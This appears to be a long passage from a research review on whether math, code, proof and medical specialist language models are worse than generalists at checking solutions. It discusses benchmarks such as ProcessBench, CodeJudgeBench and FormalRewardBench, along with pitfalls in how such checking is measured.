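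Next, testers should score the checker both with and without the unreadable replies. Suppose a specialist judges 500 right and 500 wrong solutions and gives a readable verdict on 60% of each. Among the solutions with a readable verdict, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. Counting the unreadable replies as failures lowers this to 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Counting each unreadable reply as half an acceptance, as Zhou and colleagues do, gives 68%.

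The 80% is the best guide to the specialist's judgment, but it could be too high if the specialist tends to give verdicts on the easier solutions. Comparing the specialist with the generalist only on solutions where both gave a verdict removes most of this problem, but 40% of the specialist's verdicts are still unknown. If all of those had been right, its balanced accuracy would have been 88%, and if all had been wrong, 48%. The test therefore can't show whether the specialist is better or worse than a generalist that scores 75%.

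The 48% is more relevant to someone who plans to use the checker as it is. If their software accepts work that gets no verdict, a format failure is as dangerous as leniency.

### Getting a verdict out of the model

Testers can get the missing verdicts through constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only among tokens that fit the required format. The model reasons freely, and then the software adds "Verdict:" and allows only "correct" or "incorrect" to follow.

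Reading the model's probabilities for those two words gives more information. Dividing one by their sum turns them into a score:

score = p("correct") / (p("correct") + p("incorrect")).

Testers can then use the area under the curve to distinguish poor judgment from leniency. For a checker like WizardMath, an area close to 50% would mean it can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a much larger area would mean it is mainly too lenient. WizardMath's published acceptance rates are consistent with either explanation.

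This method can mislead if the model has to give a verdict before it has reasoned, because its first impression may be much worse than its considered judgment. The ratio of the two words' probabilities also may not mean much if both are tiny because the model was about to write something else. If "incorrect" takes up more than one token, it is easier to label the options A and B, and to swap the labels on half the solutions in case the model favors one letter. Some companies don't let users see probabilities, so the fallback is to run the checker many times and use the share of runs in which it accepts the solution.

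### Trying several prompts

The choice of prompt can make a good checker look poor. Naik and colleagues had six general models judge olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded, using three prompts that all asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. The prompt that enforced a strict step-by-step check led models to reject sound proofs, which lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) also found that some prompts make a judge strict and others make it lenient, but the gap between two of its prompts closed after the researchers trained a model to judge proofs.

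In the study by Naik and colleagues, the smaller models missed more errors than the larger ones. Sometimes they repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it. In other cases they supplied a missing argument themselves and then passed the proof. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search for prompts that would prevent this, and it found a set of 12. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 led GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to the actual error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the error in only 108.

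One of the 12 prompts tells the model to try to repair the proof, and to mark it incorrect if it needs any repairs. This uses the model's tendency to fix what it reads. The same prompt might work well on a specialist that keeps solving problems when asked to grade them, but Naik and colleagues tested only general models.

Some prompts that found nearly every error also rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs. A second search therefore produced a combination of prompts meant to accept sound proofs as well. It runs the model 12 times on each proof, using eight different prompts, and accepts the proof if at least eight of the runs do. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points over the best of the three original prompts, and made the models more consistent from one run to the next. The search used only GPT-OSS-120B, but the gains carried over to the other small models.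 Some of the improvement may come from taking 12 votes instead of one.

Testers comparing a specialist with a generalist should try the same number of prompts on each and choose the best ones using solutions that aren't in the final test. Otherwise the model that was tried with more prompts will probably look better. Given what happened to DeepSeek-Math, at least one prompt should contain no worked examples. Another should repeat the required format at the end. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions after the reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed them 59.3% of the time instead of 43.8%. But its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, so a checker whose output is easier to read isn't necessarily more accurate.

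### A few steps of retraining

A specialist may still have its judgment even if no prompt helps. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied models that had trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions and then lost much of their accuracy after a further round of training. The researchers tested whether these models had become worse at reasoning or had just stopped doing it. Nudging a model to reason recovered 41% of the extra loss when the further training was on general instructions, but only 6.5% when it was on bare answers. On that evidence alone, the model trained on bare answers would seem to have lost the ability to reason.

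A small amount of retraining restored most of the lost score. One model scored 59.3% after the instruction training. A single update on correct solutions raised this to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to a model that had trained without the repetition. The researchers also ran a control to check that the updates weren't simply teaching mathematics, and after 20 updates it closed 98% of the gap in the model trained on instructions and 97% in the one trained on bare answers. They had decided in advance that recovering more than half of the gap would count as evidence against any loss beyond a habit, so they dropped the claim that there was such a loss.

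A similar test for a checker could use Wang and colleagues' shuffled labels to teach the model how to give a verdict without teaching it which solutions are right. A tester would train the specialist for a few steps on examples with random verdicts, then test it on new solutions. If its verdicts were now clearly better than chance, it must already have had the ability to judge, because random verdicts can't teach that. If they were still no better than chance, the result would be harder to interpret, since the training might also have taught the model to ignore the solutions.

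## How finished specialists compare with generalists as checkers

Few if any published comparisons take all of these precautions. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that happen to include a specialist and a generalist from the same model family but were usually designed to study something else. The results cover mathematics, code, formal proof and a little medicine, but not law.

### Finding the first wrong step

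*ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes results for several useful pairs of specialists and generalists, though it wasn't designed to compare them. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems that range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiads. The checker has to give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Its score on each of four sets of problems is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which it finds the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepts. The four scores are then averaged. When the checker was an open model, Zheng and colleagues took the majority answer from eight attempts.

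Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 45.5. Its general counterpart, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2.

| Problem set | Errors located, specialist | Errors located, generalist | Correct solutions accepted, specialist | Correct solutions accepted, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 49.8% | 62.8% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 36.0% | 46.3% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
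| OlympiadBench | 19.5% | 38.7% | 97.3% | 92.6% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 19.0% | 36.6% | 96.3% | 90.9% |

The grade-school set gives the cleanest comparison. The specialist locates 103 of the 207 errors and the generalist locates 130, a difference too large to put down to chance. Greater leniency doesn't explain the gap, because both models accept the same share of correct solutions. Trouble with its own errors doesn't explain it either, because the specialist wrote only four of the 207 wrong solutions. On the olympiad sets, the specialist accepts slightly more correct solutions but finds only about half as many errors as the generalist.

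Unreadable replies are a less likely explanation here than for the older specialists in *MR-GSM8K*, because the 72B specialist gave a readable −1 for nearly every correct solution. But it may not follow the required format when it finds an error. The prompt asks for the step number in a box, and mathematics models learn to box their final answer. A specialist that corrected a mistake and boxed the new answer would get no credit, and the published scores don't distinguish this from missing the mistake.

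The scoring is also stricter than many users need. A checker fails if it rejects a wrong solution but marks the error one step too late. The table therefore doesn't give false acceptance rates, and the specialist could be closer to the generalist at accepting or rejecting solutions than at locating errors.

Both models started from the same Qwen2.5 base model, but their later training differed. The Qwen team gave the mathematics version a long stage of further pretraining on mathematical text, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The general version had broad instruction training. Any of these stages could have produced the gap. Without scores for the base model or an earlier version of the specialist, the gap can't show that the specialist lost ability during training.

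### When the ranking depends on the metric

In the 7-billion-parameter versions of the same two models, the generalist also scored higher than the specialist (32.6 to 19.9), but it rejects many more correct solutions. On the grade-school set, it locates 40.6% of errors, compared with the specialist's 15.5%, but accepts only 33.2% of correct solutions, while the specialist accepts 100%.

On this set, the generalist scores higher than the specialist on the harmonic mean of the two rates (36.5 to 26.8), which is low when either rate is low. The specialist scores higher on their plain average (57.8 to 36.9). Neither model would be much use in practice, since the specialist passes nearly everything and the generalist rejects two thirds of good work.

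The sampling method also affects the results. Zheng and colleagues also ran the open models with greedy decoding, in which the model makes one attempt and always writes the most probable next token. The 7B generalist then accepted 66.3% of the correct grade-school solutions, twice as many as under majority voting. The 72B pair's results changed much less. Their greedy scores, averaged over the four sets, were 43.1 for the specialist and 58.5 for the generalist, almost the same gap as before.

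The gap between the small models nearly disappears when they only have to compare a final answer with a reference, without following an argument. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on answers that a rule-based program had failed to match with the reference, often because the two took different forms. At 7 billion parameters, 80% of the answers the mathematics specialist accepted were right, compared with 84% for the generalist, but the specialist accepted more of the right answers (55% compared with 51%). At 1.5 billion parameters, the two models were within one percentage point of each other on both measures.

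*ProcessBench* also tests three code specialists from the Qwen2.5-Coder series on checking mathematics, which is outside their field. The smallest scored 6.7, against 32.6 for the 7B generalist, and the 14B version scored 37.8, against 52.2 for its general counterpart. The 32B version scored higher than its counterpart, 56.1 to 49.3.

Formatting failures probably explain much of the smallest coder's result. With greedy decoding, it accepted 20.2% of correct grade-school solutions and located none of the 207 errors. A model that really rejected four fifths of all solutions would name the right step at least occasionally, so most of its replies probably contained no step number. Under majority voting, it accepted 100% of the correct solutions. If the vote ignored unreadable replies, one readable attempt out of eight would have been enough to give a verdict, and the formatting failures would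 no longer have affected the score.

### Two contrary cases in mathematics

QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 71.5, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a generalist of the same size, scored 49.3. On grade-school problems, QwQ located 81.6% of errors, compared with 49.3% for the generalist, and accepted nearly as many correct solutions.

QwQ's advantage is harder to judge on OlympiadBench. It located 61.4% of errors, compared with the generalist's 25.3%, but accepted only 54.6% of correct solutions, compared with the generalist's 95.9%. The plain average of the two rates favors the generalist, 60.6 to 58.0. QwQ would suit someone who wants to catch errors and is willing to recheck the many correct solutions it rejects.

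Most of QwQ's overall lead also depends on taking eight attempts. It leads the generalist by 22 points with eight attempts, but by only about 4 with a single attempt using greedy decoding, where the average scores are 49.1 and 45.2. Greedy decoding can make models that reason at length repeat themselves until they reach their output limit, which may explain QwQ's much lower score on a single attempt. The Qwen team has also published little about how it trained QwQ, and the training probably covered more than mathematics. Still, the result shows that a model trained to solve problems by long reasoning isn't necessarily worse at checking than an ordinary generalist.

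A specialist can also become a much better checker with further training. Zheng and colleagues took the 7B mathematics specialist, which scored 19.9 when prompted, and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels each step as right or wrong. They then trained it on PRM800K, a public set of solutions with each step marked by people, after removing problems that also appear in the benchmark. The retrained model scored 56.5, higher than the prompted 72B specialist, so the 7B specialist was still a good starting point for a checker, whatever effect its original training had. However, the retrained model no longer writes solutions, and the original specialist is no more reliable as a checker than before.

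The source of the step labels made a large difference. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares versions of the same 7B specialist trained on different labels. One version, which scored 28.9, used labels from Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that estimates how likely a model is to reach the right final answer from a given step. Another, which scored 73.5, also used automatic labels, but only for solutions where a language model reviewing the steps agreed about where the error was.

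The difference was even larger on the benchmark's 259 Omni-MATH solutions that are flawed but reach the right final answer. The version trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2% of them, the PRM800K version in 28.2%, and the version trained on the filtered labels in 56.0%. Labels that depend on reaching the right answer seem to teach a checker to judge by the answer, much as the reasoning models seemed to do when they accepted the invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium".

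### Code specialists and the model they started from

All of the Qwen models above are about two years old. A newer comparison, in code, has a better baseline because it includes the model the specialists started from. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave judges 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, one right and one wrong. The tasks were writing code, repairing it, and predicting the correct output for a test. The labels came from unit tests and known outputs, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The main score is the average accuracy over the two orders, so guessing gives 50%.

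Three of the models were made by further training a fourth, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. DeepCoder-14B was trained to write code, Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-14B was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on code, and RM-R1-14B was trained to judge answers.

| Model | Further training | Average accuracy on pairs | Right answer beats every wrong one, Gemini's code | Right answer beats every wrong one, Claude's code |
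|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.7% | 26.2% | 52.2% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Code | 66.0% | 21.5% | 49.4% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Mathematics, then code | 73.9% | 29.9% | 61.1% |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging | 63.1% | 32.3% | 52.6% |

AceReason improved by more than nine points and was better than the starting model on all three tasks. DeepCoder's gain of 1.3 points could be chance. The last two columns come from a harder test with up to five candidate answers, in which a judge succeeds only if it prefers a right answer to every wrong one. DeepCoder scored slightly below its starting model on this test, but that could also be chance. Neither specialist shows clear damage from learning to write code, and AceReason became a much better judge.

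The judging model's weak result is surprising. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data used to train judges contains too little code and mostly reflects general human preferences. RM-R1 also used its own official prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

For the other models, the prompt probably favors good solvers. The judge has to write its own answer first and then compare the candidates with it, so any improvement in solving directly helps judging. In *ProcessBench*, the checker has to review each paragraph but isn't told to solve the problem. This difference may partly explain why specialist training looks harmless or helpful in this benchmark but harmful in *ProcessBench*.

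AceReason also did better than its starting model when the judges scored answers to code-writing tasks one at a time, from 1 to 5, instead of comparing them directly. AceReason gave the right answer the higher score in 41.8% of pairs and the wrong answer the higher score in 12.4%, compared with 23.8% and 15.7% for the starting model. The remaining pairs were ties.

### Lean provers as judges of proofs

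The strongest-sounding evidence against specialists comes from formal proof. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of Lean proofs, each with one valid and one invalid proof of the same theorem. The theorems come from MiniF2F, a collection of 488 olympiad-level problems written in Lean. Lean can already check whether a finished proof is valid, but it gives an almost complete proof the same zero as a hopeless one. A model judge would be used to reward partial progress during training.

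The valid proofs come from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a large proof-writing specialist. Claude Opus 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, helped to produce the invalid ones in five ways, with 50 pairs for each. One way was to make a single small change to a valid proof. For example, a proof that a < c must combine the assumptions a < b and b < c in the right order, and the altered version swaps them. Another was to take a prover's failed attempt and add comments that explain the faulty reasoning as if it were sound. Claude also wrote Python code in place of a proof, proofs with mistakes that provers typically make, and long proofs that look sophisticated but don't work. The researchers used Lean to confirm that each invalid proof, except the Python, was readable as Lean code but failed as a proof. They also inspected 50 of the pairs by hand.

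Each model judged pairs of proofs, one valid and one invalid, in two ways. In pointwise scoring, the model rates each proof separately and succeeds if the valid one gets the higher rating, so a tie counts as a failure. In pairwise scoring, the model sees both proofs together and succeeds if it picks the valid one in both orders, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest scores, 70.1% pointwise and 59.8% pairwise. The best of the six provers, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, scored 36.4% and 24.4%. The other five scored between 0.4% and 9.4% pairwise. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that the ability to prove theorems doesn't transfer to judging proofs.

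The explanation for scores so far below 25% differs between provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nearly always chose whichever proof came first. It chose the valid proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second. Its verdicts were readable, but its average over the two orders was about 52%, hardly better than guessing. This is a real failure of judgment, at least with the prompt the researchers used.

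Gödel-Prover-V2-8B was right only 10.8% of the time when the valid proof came first and 4.8% when it came second. If it had chosen a proof every time, it would have picked the invalid one in both orders for about 85% of the pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was wrong in both orders for 98.4% of the pairs. Ulusan and colleagues say this model consistently selected the wrong proof, but as with MetaMath, it is much more likely that most of the replies contained no usable choice. They don't report how many replies were unreadable.

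The same problem may affect Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, the best prover. It was wrong in both orders for 52.8% of the pairs, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Either something about the invalid proofs led it to choose them or many of its replies were unreadable, so its 24.4% score is an uncertain measure of how well it judges proofs.

Other work on Lean makes a format problem plausible. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, requires models to define the necessary data structures before proving anything. General models usually did so, but specialized provers often didn't follow the instruction and tried to put everything into a single theorem. Ulusan and colleagues gave the provers the same prompt as the other models for each type of scoring.

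### Whether the proof benchmark shows a cost of specialization

Claude's lead over the provers in *FormalRewardBench* is weak evidence about what learning to write proofs does to a model, because Claude is presumably far larger than any of them, with very different training. The paper includes no matched generalist for any prover, and no version of a prover from before it learned to write proofs. It does include DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 at two stages, after fine-tuning and after the reinforcement learning that followed, but both versions had already learned to write proofs. They scored 6.4% and 9.2% in pairwise comparison, a difference that could be chance.

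Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored zero in pairwise comparison, which shows why a baseline matters. It is the starting model for another Lean specialist, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, which the benchmark doesn't include. If Kimina-Prover had been tested without this baseline and had also scored zero, its training in Lean might have seemed to be the cause. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) compares the two models, but only on solving ordinary mathematics problems. Training in Lean reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 78.7% on MATH and from 16.7% to 11.0% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students. This is some evidence that learning formal proof can weaken a related skill, but nobody measured the effect on checking.

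Producing the errors may also have helped Claude detect them. Ulusan and colleagues chose a general model to produce them so that the errors wouldn't reflect the habits of any one prover. But when one proof comes from DeepSeek's prover and the other from Claude, a judge can detect the difference in style, as Tan and colleagues warned. The pairs with one small change largely avoid this problem because the two proofs are nearly identical. On those pairs Claude scored 46%, hardly more than the 44% of Selene-1-70B, an open model trained to judge. The provers still did badly, with 16% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 8% for Gödel-Prover-V2-32B.

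A fairer comparison for Gödel-Prover-V2-32B is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model of the same size. The benchmark classifies it as general-purpose, although it specializes in code. The Qwen model scored 37.6% in pairwise comparison, 13 points more than the prover.

| Invalid proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Gödel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 46% | 32% | 8% |
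| Misleading comments | 52% | 44% | 28% |
| Python instead of Lean | 72% | 94% | 46% |
| Typical prover mistake | 50% | 14% | 18% |
| Long and elaborate | 60% | 4% | 22% |

Most of the coding model's lead comes from pairs where a checker only has to tell Python from Lean, which requires no understanding of the proof. Without those pairs, the coding model averages 23.5% and the prover 19%, a difference that could be due to chance. The prover does better on the long, elaborate proofs, where the coding model almost always fails.

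In pointwise scoring, the two models tie at 36.4%, but Gödel-Prover-V2-32B's score may be unreliable, so the tie may not count against the claim that provers are worse at judging. A third model, Gödel-Prover-SFT, also has an overall score of exactly 36.4%, although its scores for the five kinds of error average about 1%. The breakdown by kind of error confirms the coding model's score but doesn't include Gödel-Prover-V2-32B. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's pairwise results are also inconsistent, with an overall score of 9.4% but scores by kind of error that average about 24%.

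The benchmark results are a good reason not to use these provers as judges with an ordinary prompt. They don't show that learning to write proofs made the provers worse at judging. With the Python pairs removed, they also don't clearly show that the best prover is a worse judge than a coding model of the same size.

### Solving and checking the same problem

A specialist's main advantage as a checker should be its ability to solve more of the problems. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) tested whether a model that can solve a problem is also better at checking solutions to it. They had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 problems from *ProcessBench* and, separately, look for the first wrong step in the benchmark's solutions to those problems. Each model did both tasks three times.

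Both models checked more accurately on the problems they had solved. On MATH, GPT-5 gave the right verdict for 70.5% of the solutions to problems it had solved and 24.6% of the solutions to problems it had not. The gap was between 34 and 46 points for both models on both problem sets. This seems to support using a model that is good at solving problems as the checker, but the measurements have several flaws.

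The models were credited with finding almost no errors, probably because the benchmark numbers steps from zero and the models count from one. GPT-5 was credited with locating only 4.8% of the errors in the grade-school solutions, while the older GPT-4o had located 70% of them in the original test. In a solution to "Compute tan 315°", the human label places the first error at step 2, which gets the signs of sine and cosine wrong in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 quoted the same false statement and explained the mistake, but called it step 3 and got no credit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can miss a correct criticism attached to a neighboring step. The original prompt prints each step's number beside it, which avoids the mismatch.

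The solving scores look wrong too. GPT-5's reported score on MATH is only 30.5%, whereas the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 83.6%. The scoring program probably failed to recognize many of GPT-5's correct answers.

Even with accurate scores, the association between solving problems and checking them could come from the choice of solutions. GPT-5 accepted 87.4% of the correct MATH solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors, so its accuracy on any group of problems depends mainly on the share of solutions that are correct. If 79% of the solutions were correct for the problems it had solved and 21% for the others, its accuracies would be about 70% and 24%, even if solving a problem did not help GPT-5 check it. Easier problems do tend to have more correct solutions, and Zhang and colleagues caution that shared difficulty may explain part of their result. Comparing accuracy on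 solved and unsolved problems separately for correct and wrong solutions would remove most of this effect.

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples in which GPT-4 failed to solve a problem but accepted a correct solution to it. A lenient checker would do the same without following the argument. Neither model in the study is a specialist, so the results can't show whether specialist training preserves the link between solving and checking.

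### Medical specialists

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data, understand medical terms in patients' records. When choosing the right definition from five, the generalist scored 76.1% and the specialist 74.1%, a difference that could be chance. When deciding whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand, where guessing would score 50%, the generalist scored 58.8% and the specialist 53.1%.

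On the jargon question, the generalist alone classified 368 terms correctly, and in 367 of those cases the specialist had mistaken an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", for jargon. The specialist alone classified 197 terms correctly, and in 196 of those the generalist had missed real jargon. Much of the difference may therefore come from how readily each model labels a term jargon.

The specialist was also overconfident. Its high-probability answers were right less often than those probabilities implied, and the mismatch was larger than the generalist's. This would matter to a hospital that accepted a model's confident answers and sent only the doubtful ones to a doctor. But neither task gives the model a diagnosis or an argument to check, so the study isn't evidence that medical training damages verification. Keng and Sun also warn that they can't isolate the effect of medical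 training, because other details of UltraMedical's data and fine-tuning could be responsible. They tried to train their own controlled version, but it wasn't reliable enough to use.

*CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing medical checking. The study collected 142 model outputs that physicians had scored at 0.25 or less out of 1 on rare diagnostic cases. Four models graded these outputs, and a grade of 0.75 or more counted as approval. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, approved all 138 outputs for which it gave a valid grade. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a generalist of the same size, approved 126 of 142, and GPT-4o-mini approved 68.

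The automated graders had the correct diagnosis in the prompt, so they didn't need to work it out. In one case, HuatuoGPT's reasoning mentioned signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. The physicians marked the diagnosis wrong, but the automated graders gave it full credit.

Formatting problems can't explain HuatuoGPT's result, because only four of its grades were invalid. But some of the failed outputs were its own, and M. and colleagues found that it favored its own work, so the comparison with Llama may exaggerate its leniency toward other models. The test also included no good outputs, so it can't show whether HuatuoGPT is merely lenient or unable to tell good work from bad.

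## How checking changes while a model is trained to solve problems

Comparing finished models does not show which part of a specialist's training, if any, made it a worse checker. Outsiders can rarely work this out because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, developers seldom disclose all their training data, even for models that anyone can download.

Before-and-after studies avoid much of this problem by testing the same model at several points in its training. Its size, architecture and pretraining stay the same, so a real change in checking must come from the training in between. The best studies also train a second copy of the model for the same number of steps with a different reward. If both copies get worse at checking, the cause may be further training of any kind, but if only the copy trained to solve problems gets worse, the problem-solving training is more likely the cause.

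### Training one copy to solve and another to judge

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares two copies of each of three general Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both copies trained on the same mathematics problems for 1,000 steps of GRPO. One earned rewards for solving the problems, and the other only for judging its own solutions.

The judging copy first wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. The researchers threw out malformed and very long solutions, along with any problem the model never solved. From the rest, they chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. The model then judged these solutions and earned a reward for each correct verdict.

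To test all the models on the same work, the researchers had them judge solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, averaged over eight attempts.

| Model size | Before training | After solving-only training | After judging-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) |
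| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) |

Training the models to solve problems had no consistent effect on their ability to check work. The 3B model got worse at checking, the 7B model improved by about as much, and the average change across the three sizes was almost exactly zero. Training only on judging improved checking at every size, but at 7B it beat training only on solving by less than a point.

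One result at 7B is thin evidence that larger models learn to check as they learn to solve, and the study has no larger models. The results also come without error bars or repeat runs. If the test had one solution for each of the roughly 1,500 benchmark problems, the choice of problems could probably shift a result by two or three points, so the changes at 3B and 7B may be real for these particular copies. But a second training run with a different random seed might give different results, and a single run can't show how different.

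The 1.5B model's large gain may be partly due to format. Before training, it gave the right verdict 45.6% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. Either many of its replies contained no readable verdict or it favored the wrong one. A thousand steps of practice at giving verdicts would help with both problems, even if the model learned little about mathematics. The paper reports only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish leniency from poor judgment.

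All three models had also been through Qwen's post-training before the study began. If that training had damaged their checking, the baseline would already include the damage.

The researchers also tested whether the 1.5B model's verdicts could help it choose among its own answers. They compared majority voting, which takes the most common answer, with voting that also counts the verdicts. The verdicts were of little use before training, and solving-only training didn't make them useful. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy by 3.6 points before training and by 2.2 points after solving-only training. On the MATH500 competition problems, adding them raised accuracy by 0.2 points before and lowered it by 1.2 points after. After judging-only training, the verdicts raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.2 points and did not lower it on Minerva.

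### Solving scores after judging-only training

The copies that practiced only judging were about as good at solving as the copies that practiced solving, and they wrote much shorter solutions. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Solving accuracy, trained to solve | Solving accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per solution, trained to solve | Tokens per solution, trained to judge |
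|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Some individual benchmarks show larger differences than the averages. At 7B, the judging copy was ahead on MATH500 (74.7% to 70.9%) but behind on the 2025 AIME (11.7% to 18.1%). The AIME has only 30 problems, so a six-point gap is about two problems.

More seriously, these results don't include the models' solving scores before training, so "as good as solving-only training" could mean that neither kind of training did much. The voting test partly fills this gap for the 1.5B model. Solving-only training raised its majority-vote accuracy from 52.2% to 54.2% on MATH500 and from 22.4% to 23.4% on OlympiadBench. Single attempts may have improved more, because voting already removes many scattered mistakes. But if solving improved only slightly, it is less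 surprising that checking didn't improve.

Another experiment supports the idea that practice at judging carries over to solving. The researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue from those steps. The judging copy recovered from the mistakes far more often than the original model, and the solving copy only slightly more often. A model that can recognize a bad step has less need to write a long solution to recover from it.

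In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5 base models. They trained one version of each model only to solve problems and another to solve problems and judge its own solutions. At 1.5 billion parameters, the solving-only version judged 26.8% of its own solutions correctly, compared with 74.5% for the version trained on both tasks.

The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because the model has to do more than say whether a solution is right. It has to give the exact score that the training program would give: 1 for a right answer in a box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in a box, or −1 for an answer with no box. The solving-only version scored below the 33% or so expected from picking one of the three at random, so it probably often gave no valid score or didn't follow the marking scheme. Each version also judged its own solutions, so the two were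 tested on different sets of solutions. Although the result is good evidence that practice at judging helps, it only weakly supports the idea that practice at solving does harm.

### Why self-checking can seem to improve

A model that accepts every answer becomes more accurate at judging its own work just by solving more problems correctly. *FABSVer* calls this "free-riding". In its training runs, which rewarded both solving and judging, the two rewards rose almost together at first. Training put little pressure on the models to learn to spot their own errors until their solving improved more slowly.

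Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers expose free-riding, and they can also reveal when training has changed how strict a model is without improving its judgment. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) measured how often tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. When a model began with a high rate of one error, reinforcement learning tended to reduce it while increasing the other. Both rates fell only on the easiest problems, or when the first rate was already low. A change in strictness alone would produce this pattern, and the paper warns that self-verification may even deteriorate. Specialist models in practical use are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so the warning may not apply to them.

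Checking seems to hold up better for facts. In the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, models' ability to confirm invented facts outlasted their ability to state them. Larger models kept more of the ability to confirm, as did models that had studied the facts for longer before training moved on. The loss on the original sentences, the usual warning sign for forgetting, rose as the models forgot how to state the facts, but it rose just as much while they could still confirm them. So a developer who watched only the loss would overestimate the damage to checking.

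In the same study, however, the smaller versions of commercial models had lost more of their ability to reject false statements, relative to the larger versions, than of their ability to accept true ones. Developers often make these smaller models by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs), but their size may also contribute to the loss. Many specialists are small distilled models, and this kind of loss would make them more likely to accept incorrect work.

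### Base and trained Qwen models as checkers

The widest before-and-after comparison comes from Lu and colleagues. Their 37 models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and include Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, each in base and post-trained versions, as well as four reasoning models from DeepSeek. The nine tasks fall into three groups:

- **Logic and computation:** satisfying logical formulas, completing Sudoku grids and multiplying matrices.
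- **Mathematics:** grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from AIME.
- **Knowledge:** everyday common sense, graduate-level science, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU.

Each model solved the problems and judged the models' answers. Lu and colleagues reported the results separately for a model's own answers, those from other models in its family, and those from other families.

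The before-and-after comparison covered 12 Qwen base models and their post-trained versions. After post-training, both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models accepted more of their own wrong answers and had lower verifier gain on their own answers, although they also rejected fewer of their own right answers. For Qwen3, gain also fell on answers from the same family. Gain on answers from other families rose in both series, more so for Qwen3.

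After post-training, the models had trouble mainly with checking their own answers. Worse judgment overall, or more leniency toward all answers, can't alone explain this, because either would also have made the models less useful for checking answers from other model families. However, the models' own answers also changed during training. The trained models solved far more problems, so their remaining mistakes presumably came from harder problems and were harder for any checker to catch.

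A direct test would have the base model judge the trained model's answers. If the base model accepted as many of the wrong ones as the trained model does, the cause would be the answers rather than a change in the checker. Lu and colleagues tested every pairing, including this one, but their published averages combine them.

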